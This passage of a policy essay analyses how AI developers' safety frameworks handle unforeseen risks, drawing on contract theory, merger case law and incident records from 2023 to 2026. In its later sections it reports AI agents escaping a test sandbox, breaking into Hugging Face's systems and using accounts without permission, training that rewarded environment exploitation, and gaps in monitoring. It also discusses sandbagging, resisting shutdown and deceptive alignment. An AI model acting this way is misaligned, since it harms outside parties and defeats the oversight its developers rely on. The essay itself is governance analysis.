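Standard decision theory barely accounts for this kind of doubt. It describes a person who lists every possible outcome, gives each one a probability and adjusts the probabilities as evidence comes in. If she discovers an outcome that wasn't on her list, she has no probability for it to adjust.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø worked out how a consistent person might handle such discoveries. In 2013 they proposed reverse Bayesianism, a rule under which a discovery may lower the probabilities of the old outcomes but leaves the ratios between them unchanged. In *Awareness of Unawareness* (2017), they considered a person who expects to make discoveries. She adds "something I can't now describe" to her list of outcomes, and her choices show how likely she thinks it is and how good or bad she expects it to be.

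Suppose some drafters think the first severe AI incident has a 50% chance of involving biology, a 30% chance of involving hacking and a 20% chance of involving something else. They then learn of a new danger and put it at 10%. If they take all of that from "something else", biology and hacking stay at 50% and 30%. If the discovery instead convinces them that there is as much left to find as before, "something else" stays at 20%, and biology and hacking fall to 43.75% and 26.25%. The ratio of biology to hacking is five to three in both cases. The theory doesn't determine which response is right, because a discovery can leave a reasonable person feeling either more or less ignorant.

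It makes sense for drafters to plan for "something else". A company that gives this a 20% probability and spends nothing on it must believe that nothing useful can be done. However, the theory only organises existing judgements. It can't show whether 20% is right, and a company that would benefit from a lower figure can choose one.

### How hard to look

Tirole returned to incomplete contracts in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (2009), where he asked how much effort the parties will put into finding what they have missed. A buyer and a seller start from a standard design that may turn out to be wrong. Before signing, they can put effort into looking for a better one. If they don't find it and the standard design is wrong, they will have to adapt it later, when the seller can charge for his cooperation.

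In a simplified version with invented numbers, the design is wrong one time in five. Adapting it later costs the seller 10 and is worth 50 to the buyer. They split the gain of 40 equally, so she pays him 30. Finding the problem before signing would have saved the two of them 10 in total, but it would have saved her 30, assuming the original price stayed the same. A search certain to find any problem is therefore worth 2 on average to the two of them together and 6 to her. She would pay a lawyer 5 for it, which wastes 3 because that is how much the fee exceeds the joint saving. Tirole concludes that contracts can be too complete, because some spending on foresight only moves money from one party to the other.

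A developer has the opposite incentive. In the penalty default example, waiting for safeguards against an unlisted capability would save society $0.6 billion on average but leave the company $0.3 billion worse off. Suppose a search costing $5 million has a 1% chance of finding such a capability. The search is worth $6 million to society on average, so it should be done. But the company would prefer not to search even if it were free, which is a good reason to require the search.

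### What a list implies about its omissions

Listing some dangers can also weaken protection against the rest, so a longer list is not always safer. Kim-Sau Chung and Lance Fortnow study this problem in *Loopholes* (2016), using the example of a bill of rights. The writer knows that there may be circumstances she cannot imagine. Someone who interprets the text much later has to decide whether she left out a right because she rejected it or because she never thought of it. The interpreter has to infer this from how she treated the cases she did think of.

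The more careful the writer of a list was, the more likely it seems that she left a danger off deliberately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is an even chance the writer would have wanted a certain danger covered, and is sure she would have listed it if she had wanted it covered and thought of it. If the danger is not on the list, the chance that she would have wanted it covered falls to 44% if she wrote in haste and overlooked four dangers in five, and to 17% if she was careful and overlooked only one in five.

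Some opponents of a bill of rights made a similar argument in America in the 1780s. The Ninth Amendment to the US Constitution addressed it by providing that the listing of certain rights "shall not be construed to deny or disparage others retained by the people". A safety framework could include a sentence like that about dangers, and OpenAI once came close to writing one.

### A duty to search

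OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed "seeking out unknown-unknowns" as one of its five key elements. The company tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. It called this list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised a continual process for finding new categories. Its Preparedness team had to watch for them, argue for adding them and send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, leadership and the Board.

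The promise was prominent at the time. Aleksander Madry of OpenAI repeated it in a statement on US Senator Chuck Schumer's website. In his talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, he called "paranoia" a guiding principle, because a team that carefully tests the obvious things may still miss something important.

OpenAI even gave unknown unknowns a row on its sample scorecard, where it rated them "low" both before and after safeguards. The ratings were only illustrative, but they show how difficult the idea is to apply. The same framework barred OpenAI from releasing a model that scored "high" after safeguards, so a high score in this row should have stopped a release. But OpenAI defined levels only for the other four categories. It is also hard to see what evidence could justify a "low" rating for risks that nobody has identified. A score for how thoroughly staff had searched for such risks would have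 made more sense.

OpenAI replaced the beta with version 2 in April 2025. The new text has no section on unknown unknowns and doesn't assign any named team to find them.

| | Beta, 2023 | Version 2, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| View of the list | "Almost certainly not exhaustive" | "A limited number" of capabilities could pose new severe risks |
| Search for unlisted risks | Continual process, run by the Preparedness team | General risk assessment, with no team named |
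| Adding a category | Team makes the case in its monthly report | Risk must meet five criteria |
| Risks not yet ready for tracking | No separate list | Research Categories |
| Sudden new risks | Fast-track review and at least yearly safety drills | Fast-track review |

Version 2 keeps part of the search. OpenAI assesses risks using its own research and, where appropriate, input from outside experts and government, and it reviews its tracked categories periodically or when it learns something significant. But this process is mainly for sorting risks that somebody has already noticed. Once OpenAI determines that a capability presents a real risk of severe harm, it "may decide" to monitor that capability.

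In its change log for version 2, OpenAI explains why it gave safety drills a lower priority, but doesn't mention that it had removed the duty to seek unknown unknowns. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warned at the time that the log was incomplete. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split, with some praising clearer categories and a stronger emphasis on emerging threats such as models that copy themselves or evade safeguards. They had a point, because a vague duty to look for anything may achieve less than funded research on five named problems, but OpenAI could have kept both.

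A duty to search also depends on somebody doing the work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Under the beta, disbanding the team would have left nobody to perform a written duty, so outsiders would have had a specific question to ask. They have less to ask about under Version 2.

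Other developers' written frameworks do little better. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most scored near zero on identifying unknown risks through open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers without a fixed list. Their frameworks concentrated on predefined categories of risk and set out no process for detecting emerging threats.

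| | Median developer | Best score on each criterion, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| All criteria | 18% | 54% |

The combined figures describe an imaginary company that matches the best of the twelve on every criterion. Stelling and colleagues treat them as evidence that developers could do much better with methods already in use. The low scores need careful reading, because the team, from the organisation SaferAI, scored written commitments, and a company that searches hard for unlisted risks without promising to do so would get no credit. Scoring also involved judgement, and the benchmark came from earlier work led by one of the team. But scoring choices alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap on the simple question of whether a developer has committed to looking for unlisted risks.

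### Provisional lists and the measurability test

A provisional list gives a suspected danger somewhere to go before anyone understands it well enough to set a threshold. OpenAI has five Research Categories of this kind:

- long-range autonomy, or carrying out a long series of actions without human direction;
- sandbagging, or performing differently on tests than in real use;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes surviving and resisting shutdown;
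- undermining safeguards;
- nuclear and radiological threats.

For each one, OpenAI promises to develop threat models, work on better measurements and share summaries of its findings where feasible.

A risk must meet all five of OpenAI's criteria to become a tracked category, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The company must be able to identify a causal pathway to harm (plausible) and build or adopt tests that closely track it (measurable). The harm must be severe, not already achievable with existing tools (net new), and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

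A newly discovered threat can meet the requirement that a risk be measurable even if nobody has built a test for it yet. OpenAI requires only that it can construct or adopt a test, which it might do quickly for something like a new method of hacking. For threats that are easy to test, the requirement causes only a delay. The plausibility criterion would be the first obstacle for an unforeseen threat, because nobody can trace the pathway to a harm they haven't imagined.

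The criterion is a greater obstacle to tracking dangers that are hard to measure, including some that aren't new. OpenAI tracked nuclear threats in 2023 and moved them to the research list in 2025, partly because it could not fully study them outside a classified setting. Sandbagging is an even harder case, because a model that hides its abilities makes every other test less reliable. If staff can't measure sandbagging well, they have more reason to worry about the tracked categories, but that difficulty also helps keep sandbagging off the tracked list.

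OpenAI partly makes up for this by attaching duties to the research list. If its staff find sandbagging, for instance, they should work around it or assume a conservative upper limit for what the model can do. If a model has High or Critical capability in any tracked category, OpenAI may also require a report on safeguards against misalignment, where the model itself acts against human intentions. But these duties mostly support the tracked categories, so a model that was dangerous only in some untracked way might not trigger any of them.

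One argument for the criterion is that a threshold nobody can measure is easy to ignore and may give false reassurance. But drafters have an option between a full threshold and a research project. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. The company could similarly apply temporary safeguards against a severe and plausible danger that it can't yet measure, and keep them in place until it has a test.

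Persuasion shows what can happen to a risk that doesn't fit a framework's criteria. OpenAI removed it from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, saying that it didn't meet the criteria and that many of the problems needed society-level solutions. OpenAI said it would address persuasion in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning and investigating misuse. Thirteen months later, its Frontier Governance Framework included a closely related risk, harmful manipulation, as one of four categories. OpenAI wrote that document to meet legal requirements, and the European Union's Code of Practice names harmful manipulation as a risk that developers must address, so the company can't simply drop the category. It still calls its approach exploratory and has set no detailed tiers for the risk.

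### Open clauses and the risks the law covers

An open clause is meant to cover dangers that the rules don't list. A well-known example is in the US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires employers to follow specific safety standards and also to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. An inspector can therefore act on a danger that no standard mentions. But the employer or its industry must have known about the hazard, so the clause doesn't cover dangers that nobody knew about.

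California's Senate Bill 53 has a similar limit. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or the equivalent of a serious crime such as murder or theft, or evading the control of its developer or user.

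The law covers only foreseeable risks, but this excludes less than it seems to. Courts usually ask what a reasonable person in the company's position would have anticipated, so a developer that never looked for a risk would not have a good excuse for missing it. A danger that surprises everyone once also becomes foreseeable afterwards. The list of three probably excludes more, since a developer could easily foresee that a model might help manipulate an election, and that risk would still fall outside the definition. The third item is the most open, because it describes the model's behaviour without specifying how the harm would follow.

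The EU's AI Act also uses foreseeability, defining systemic risk partly by its "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects. But developers who sign the Code of Practice, which they can use to show compliance with the Act, must search much more widely. They start from broad types of risk, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, and list the risks their own model might cause. They must consider information about similar models, including serious incidents and near misses. Their evaluations must also include open-ended testing to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties".

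| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Must the risk be foreseeable? | Yes | Effects must be actual or reasonably foreseeable |
| Harm covered | Deaths, serious injuries and property damage above a set level | Public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society as a whole |
| Sources of harm | Three listed | Four that developers must always assess, plus others they identify |
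| Search for unlisted risks | No separate duty | Yes, including open-ended testing |
| Review of the framework | At least yearly | At least yearly, and after certain events |

The Code is the best existing model for this position, because it requires developers to look for risks beyond its short mandatory list. Its weakness is that the developer conducts the search and decides whether a newly found risk counts as systemic. A company that wanted a short list could search without much imagination, and the regulator would struggle to prove that the company should have found more.

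OpenAI has responded cautiously to both laws. Its Frontier Governance Framework defines systemic risk as including "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", which closely follows the Californian wording. The company says it will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels. This could in principle work as an open clause, since a new danger might fit the definition, but OpenAI judges acceptability largely through tiers, which it has worked out for only three of the four categories it currently addresses.

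### Guiding principles

In *Overcoming Contractual Incompleteness*, the Swedish lawyer David Frydlinger and Oliver Hart recommend a different kind of general term. The parties agree on principles such as loyalty, honesty and equity, write them into the contract and use them to settle whatever the detailed terms don't cover. The argument builds on Hart's work with Moore on contracts as reference points. Shared principles bring the parties' expectations closer together, so whatever they decide after a surprise is less likely to leave one of them feeling cheated.

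In an article with Kate Vitasek, Frydlinger and Hart describe how a health authority on Vancouver Island and a group of hospital doctors used this approach after years of conflict. The two sides worked out shared aims and principles before agreeing on the details. This is encouraging, but they had to keep working with each other and could complain directly when they thought the other had broken a principle. Members of the public have no such relationship with a developer and don't help write its principles.

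Principles can also lead staff to choose the wrong measure. In both the beta and version 2, OpenAI tells its Safety Advisory Group to recommend measures that are as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible while still reducing severe risk. This is sensible when staff understand a danger well enough to target it. If they don't, a broad measure such as delaying a release may be the only one likely to work, and the principle discourages it. A better principle for surprises could be that staff should choose the measure that is easiest to reverse when they can't explain a worrying result.

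### A duty to reopen the text

Some dangers will appear only after the text is in force, however well drafters search for them. A reopening duty requires the developer to review the whole text at set times or after certain events. Signatories of the EU Code must assess their frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think a framework is no longer adequate. Serious incidents and near misses can be such grounds, including incidents involving other companies' models. SB 53 requires a yearly review and calls for developers to describe what would trigger an update.

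OpenAI follows a similar schedule and lists incidents elsewhere in the industry among the factors its lawyers will consider. It also promises to record foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasons for accepting a model's risks. This is useful because staff write down the conditions before they are under pressure to defend a released model. Staff can include broad signs of trouble, such as a safeguard failing for reasons nobody understands, without predicting their causes.

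OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, soon after its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said that the breach was not the only reason. Its models were also approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, also connects the rewrite with the cyber capabilities of Astra, then unreleased. OpenAI was therefore revising its framework under pressure, though not purely because of a surprise.

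The rewrite also raises the question of what should happen while the text is open. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, but a duty to reopen the text would not by itself have required either. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company contains models during research and monitors them in internal use. Companies can evidently change their practices before a new framework is finished, but if the change is voluntary, they may also carry on as before until then. Drafters could prevent this by adding a temporary restriction to the duty to reopen, such as a bar on wider access to the affected models until the review is complete.

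Reopening the text doesn't necessarily make it stronger either. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions made commitments weaker or less specific without clear justification. A company can respond to a surprise by adding a duty, but it can also use the surprise to drop a duty that has become expensive.

### How open clauses fare in court

Company mergers provide a long record of attempts to enforce open clauses. Months can pass between signing a merger agreement and completing it, so the buyer usually insists on the right to withdraw if the target suffers a "material adverse effect". The agreement rarely defines this in numbers. In *IBP v. Tyson* (2001), the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears many of the largest American merger disputes, described such a clause as protection against "unknown events" that substantially threaten the target's earnings over a significant period.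 The court then ordered the reluctant buyer to complete the merger.

Buyers kept losing in Delaware until *Akorn v. Fresenius* in 2018. The German healthcare company Fresenius had agreed in 2017 to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, for about $4.3 billion. Akorn's business then collapsed, and its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation fell by 55% that year. Fresenius also found serious problems with the reliability of the data Akorn gave to regulators. The court estimated that these problems would cost about $900 million, or 21% of Akorn's value under the deal. It let Fresenius withdraw, and the Delaware Supreme Court agreed.

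Akorn argued that Fresenius couldn't rely on risks it knew about when it signed, but the court rejected this because the clause made no exception for known risks. An open clause can therefore apply without an argument over what anyone foresaw, an advantage over a definition like California's. The case also shows how much proof a court may want. Fresenius had evidence that Akorn's profits had fallen sharply and that the fall would last, and it had the resources for a full trial.

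Few merger agreements signed in 2019 mentioned a pandemic, so the pandemic seemed an ideal test. In *Snow Phipps v. KCake* (2021), a buyer tried to get out of purchasing DecoPac, a supplier of cake decorations whose sales had fallen steeply. Sales had already begun to recover, so the court found that the fall was not lasting and ordered the buyer to complete the deal.

*AB Stable v. MAPS Hotels* (2020) concerned a $5.8 billion sale of 15 luxury hotels. The agreement's open clause, meant for unknown events, excluded "calamities", and the court held that a pandemic was one. But the buyer could still back out because the seller had broken a more specific promise to run the hotels in the ordinary way, consistent with past practice. The seller had closed two hotels and greatly reduced services at others. It had good reasons, but the promise made no exception for them. The specific promise therefore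 protected the buyer against an event that neither side had foreseen, while the open clause did not.

These cases may understate the effect of open clauses, because only some disputes reach judgment and a threat to use the clause can be enough to change a deal. In 2020 the luxury goods company LVMH claimed, among other complaints, that Tiffany had suffered a material adverse effect, and the two companies settled on a price about $400 million lower. Tiffany did not concede the point, but the uncertainty gave both sides a reason to compromise.

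An open clause in a safety framework would be harder to enforce than one in a merger agreement. A buyer facing a bad merger has billions of dollars at stake, access to the target's records and a court to go to. The public has none of these when a developer decides that a new danger is not serious enough. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation remains unclear. A vaguer clause will make a violation harder to show.

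### Courts that release people from promises

Courts can also respond to the unforeseen without an open clause. In *Courts of Law and Unforeseen Contingencies*, Anderlini, Felli and Postlewaite model a court that can see afterwards whether an unforeseen event has occurred. The court may then enforce the contract, or void it and leave the parties to negotiate a new one. Voiding the contract protects the parties against risks they couldn't insure against when they signed, but it also makes them less willing to invest in the relationship, because they can't count on the agreed terms.

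Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seller has promised to deliver a good for 50, and an unforeseen event raises his cost to 100. If the court enforces the contract, he loses 50. If the court voids it and the good is worth 140 to the buyer, they might split the gain of 40 by agreeing on a new price of 120, leaving him a profit of 20. But the buyer may have earlier spent money to raise the good's value to her from 120 to 140. She would have kept all of that extra 20 under the old contract but keeps only 10 under the new one, so a buyer who expects courts to void contracts will invest less.

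The best rule for the court is to enforce contracts after small shocks and void them after large ones. Anderlini and colleagues find that American courts already do something like this. Courts may excuse a party if an event has made its promise extremely burdensome or has destroyed the purpose of the contract. They often ask whether the parties foresaw the event rather than whether they could have. In one case, a company had a contract to cut timber on government land. A fire on neighbouring land created an unexpected need for remedial work, and the court let the government cancel the contract.

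In all these cases the court removes a duty, whereas a new AI danger usually requires an additional one. The court in the model cannot write new terms. If judges applied the same doctrines to safety frameworks, the developer would be the party asking for relief. It might argue that a rival's sudden progress had made an old promise to delay its models far more burdensome than anyone expected. The people protected by the promise would then bear the risk of that unexpected change.

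Drafters who expect surprises should therefore say who bears the burden when one occurs. They could write that an unforeseen danger suspends the developer's permission to release a model, and that the developer must still meet its safety duties if it faces an unforeseen expense.

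## What the frameworks failed to foresee, 2023 to 2026

Developers need open clauses, a duty to search or a trusted person to decide if most of the dangers they run into are ones nobody imagined. If they had named most of those dangers but written no rules for them, they would do better to finish the rules. The record since 2023 is short, but developers have published enough to compare what they wrote with what happened.

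A gap counts as unforeseen here only if the drafters had no description of the danger good enough to write a duty around. Requiring a more detailed description would make any event unforeseen, since nobody in 2023 could have named the company whose systems OpenAI's agents would break into three years later. If the drafters had a usable description but wrote no duty, the danger was foreseen but left undefined. If they couldn't state a level that an outsider could check, it was foreseen but unverifiable. They may also have known what duty was needed and found it too costly. Maskin had in mind the cost of writing a term down, but the costs in these cases come mostly from carrying it out.

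### Anthropic's undefined safety levels

In September 2023, Anthropic expected to start following some of its safety rules before it could write the rest. It modelled its AI safety levels loosely on laboratory biosafety levels. Unlike the highest biosafety levels, which deal with known pathogens, the higher AI levels were for systems that nobody had built. Anthropic therefore defined levels 2 and 3, and promised to define the capabilities and warning tests for level 4 before it first trained a level 3 model. It would do the same for each later level before training a model at the level below.

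Anthropic also published a guess about level 4. A model might qualify if AI had become the main source of national security risk in an area such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, if the model could copy itself and gather resources in the real world indefinitely, or if its weights would greatly help a malicious AI programme. Anthropic also sketched protections, including outside audits and security that would make theft prohibitively costly even for a state. It warned that the final version would probably look very different.

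Anthropic correctly expected the level 3 requirements to become relevant within a year or two, and activated them in May 2025, twenty months later. But it set one threshold too low. Under the 2023 policy, a model reached level 3 if it passed half of a set of tasks that were simpler steps towards copying itself and would each take an expert about two to eight hours. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint that only prompted more testing and preparation. It explained that it had wanted a threshold in place while it worked out what the threat was, and that it no longer thought such abilities called for level 3 protections.

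Anthropic defined level 4 only in part. By May 2025, it had described capabilities that it expected to require level 4 safeguards, such as the ability to raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the standard of a world-class state weapons programme. It left the details of the safeguards to a future update, but promised to describe them before training or deploying a model that reached the threshold.

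By then Anthropic had also dropped its original deadline, which was to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It did so in March 2025, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't fall naturally into levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It upgraded them to level 3 within about two months, so the deadline would have mattered soon after Anthropic removed it.

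In February 2026, Anthropic restructured the policy before its models had reached the later levels. Anthropic gave three reasons:

- It often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, as with the inconclusive biology tests, so it had a weak case for asking others to act.
- The political climate in the United States had turned against regulation and towards competitiveness and growth.
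- One company would find the later requirements very hard to meet alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described security against the most capable states' top-priority operations as "currently not possible".

Anthropic considered defining levels 4 and 5 so that they would be easy to comply with, but rejected this because it would have undermined the purpose of the policy.

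The ambiguity of the thresholds comes closest of the three reasons to being a surprise, because Anthropic admits that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it expected. Even so, Anthropic had warned in its 2023 policy that evaluations were fundamentally difficult and that experts disagreed about which threats mattered. It had also recognised early on that it might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone, and had hoped that governments would see the dangers by the time it needed their help. That hope was too optimistic, but Anthropic knew it was relying on it and could have written down what it would do if the help didn't come.

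The problem of less careful rivals, which Anthropic now gives as the main reason for the new structure, was not new either. The exceptions for reckless developers and unprotected competitors, discussed under the third position, already covered part of it. A footnote in the 2023 policy addressed ordinary competitors more directly. Anthropic measured the risk from its models against a world without other advanced AI systems, so a catastrophic risk from another company's models did not make one from Anthropic's acceptable. Its stated aim was to avoid a "race to the bottom".

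Anthropic gave almost the opposite answer in its later exception for competitors without safeguards. It reasoned that it could lower its own safeguards in that situation because it would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. The 2026 rewrite based the policy on this reasoning. Anthropic noted at the time that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while developers with weak protections went ahead.

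In 2023, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. It also foresaw the dangers that the later safety levels were meant to address, but left those levels undefined. When it came to define them, it decided that it could not accept the necessary duties alone. The policy needed a rule for the period before the missing levels were ready, and the promise to write them by a certain point was too easy to withdraw. A longer list of threats or more time for drafting would not have helped.

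### Cyber capability and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's policy has never contained a separate threshold for hacking, although the company named cyber threats as a form of catastrophic misuse at the start, in 2023. It said that before releasing a level 3 model, it would have experts try to get dangerous help with cyberattacks from the model. It also expected to work with cyber experts on threat models and evaluations before the risks became substantial. *Responsible Scaling*, a review of company policies by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommended that developers set separate thresholds for biological and cyber misuse.

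By May 2025, cyber operations was the only entry on Anthropic's list of capabilities that needed significant investigation. Anthropic defined this capability as the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, and gave examples. It chose not to set a threshold because stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary, for instance if defenders benefited from the same abilities. In the meantime, it would consult experts, test models before or after release, and consider tiered access or phased release for models with advanced cyber skills.

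The current policy has neither that list nor a cyber threshold. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. A high score on a hacking test does not in itself trigger anything in the policy, but hacking skill could still matter indirectly, for example by helping a misaligned system commit sabotage. Anthropic can also discuss cyber risk in its Risk Reports, which must cover the listed threats at a minimum and explain how the company chose which risks to assess.

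Anthropic nevertheless limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. A cyber threshold can't have required this, because the 2025 version of Anthropic's framework had none and the change log records no later addition or removal of one. Its plans for the other four thresholds don't restrict a model to selected customers either. Anthropic expressly commits to delaying releases in only two situations. Both involve a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research, and both depend on what competitors are doing.

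Within the policy, the most likely basis for restricting Mythos Preview is therefore Anthropic's own discretion. A revision effective 2 April 2026 made explicit that the company might pause development or deployment even where its commitments about competitors didn't apply. Anthropic described the change as mostly a clarification. Under the current text, the company would "strongly consider" such a pause. Mythos Preview doesn't appear in the policy or its change log, so readers can't learn from either what evidence led to the restriction or what would justify lifting it.

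This case gives some support to people who trust discretion, because the company held back a model when no rule required it to. But its policy would also have allowed a general release. In 2025, Anthropic had suggested limited access as one measure for models with advanced cyber skills. It had foreseen both the capability and a suitable response, but here too its policy did not define a duty to act on them.

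### Astra and the missing Critical safeguards

OpenAI's 2025 framework did include cyber thresholds. A model counted as Critical if, given the right tools, it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also counted as Critical if it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards for such a model, so the rule was to halt further development, as it was for Critical biological capability.

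The rule became relevant on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was expanding its tests and pausing internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It would also slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that some Astra training and testing was already running under the new controls, but that a significant number of other workloads remained paused. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical, the first it had placed at that level, and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

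This worked better than Anthropic's promise to define the missing level later. OpenAI had decided in advance what would follow if a safeguard was undefined, so it had a reason to act on a suspicion before the evidence was complete. It also had to write the missing standard before it could release its model, which is the incentive a penalty default is supposed to create.

The framework called for a halt, but OpenAI described a slowdown. The company could argue that it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating in August, or that it had specified the missing safeguards by the time work continued. Either argument may be correct, but OpenAI judged both itself. It was also deciding what counted as sufficient protection while it had a valuable model still to release.

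### The Hugging Face incident

The same framework did much less to protect against danger during testing. For a model with High cyber capability, one step below Critical, OpenAI required security controls during development. It required safeguards against misuse only before external release, and safeguards against misalignment only for "large-scale internal deployment". A test is not an external release, and it is unclear whether a test with many agents would count as a large internal deployment. OpenAI required safeguards throughout development only at the Critical level, where they applied regardless of its release plans.

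OpenAI wanted its tests to measure the full extent of a model's abilities, which safeguards can hide, so staff had a good reason to turn some safeguards off. An if-then commitment assumes that the developer can run the test safely and then apply whatever protections the result calls for, but in July 2026 the test itself caused harm.

OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, and had left its deployment safeguards off to estimate the models' maximum ability (OpenAI, 2026). The agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for solutions to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. The agents had also used a small number of accounts on other services without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident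 mainly to a research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved.

OpenAI never intended to release that research model, and many of the framework's duties begin at release. A developer could therefore keep every promise about deployment and still have no tested safeguards around a powerful model it uses only for research.

OpenAI had described the general danger in its framework fifteen months before the incident. In the entry on High cyber capability, it warned that autonomous models able to bypass "sandboxing or monitoring services" could undermine its ability to manage every other risk. (A sandbox is an isolated environment for running software safely.) But the corresponding duty applied only to large-scale internal deployment.

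Anthropic had described several parts of the problem even earlier. Its 2023 policy included the risk that a model might escape during internal use, and warned that it would be hard to predict what a large group of cooperating models could do. At level 3, Anthropic planned to monitor internal activity, including training, for unexpected attempts by AI systems to act in the real world. OpenAI could have adopted a similar duty in 2025 without imagining this particular attack.

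OpenAI had more specific warnings in the weeks before the breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had noticed models reaching the open internet in late May. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity that staff traced to the agents, but the people on call decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. By July, the company had evidence of the problem, but the people who had seen it may not have understood how serious it was.

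In August, OpenAI said its monitoring had been incomplete. It had concentrated on internal deployments of its most advanced models and on its main reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. It considered these the most dangerous because they combined strong abilities with access to tools and sensitive systems. It had not applied the same monitoring to all other training runs, or to all other tool use by finished models. The new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the model use it covers. OpenAI explained its earlier choice in terms of risk, but the extra computing also gives a company an obvious reason to monitor selectively.

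OpenAI first paused research-cluster work in which advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. The two-week training pause and the delay to its largest run, mentioned earlier, gave it time to strengthen the test environments and extend the monitoring. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and every use of Astra that involves tools.

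It also changed what happens after an alarm. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, staff had let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new procedure, the same uncertainty should lead to a pause, even if staff don't yet understand the danger. A framework could have included such a rule from the beginning.

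OpenAI concluded that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and it plans to revise the framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment. This amounts to admitting that the existing text was too narrow, but not that nobody could have imagined the danger. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that later tests suggest the safeguards it was then using in its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, the company already had the means to prevent it and chose not to use them during the evaluation.

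OpenAI also found the behaviour easy to reproduce once it knew what to look for. It built a simulation from the hardest tasks in the original evaluation and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI could presumably have built a similar test before July, which counts in favour of the open-ended testing that supporters of the fourth position recommend. But these are OpenAI's own results, and its claim about prevention concerns something nobody can now observe.

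The incident is best classified as one where OpenAI foresaw the danger but did not define its duty during testing. Some of the details probably surprised the company, which called the incident unprecedented. But a rule to monitor any advanced model with access to tools, and to stop when an alarm remains unexplained, would have covered those details without naming them.

### Manipulation and deception

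The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, set thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. Google DeepMind has since added two risks. In February 2025 it added an approach to deceptive alignment, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

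Both risks were already known. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that a misaligned model might be aware enough to hide its abilities during tests. OpenAI was tracking persuasion by the end of 2023, several months before Google DeepMind published its first framework. The date a risk enters a framework is therefore poor evidence of when people first thought of it.

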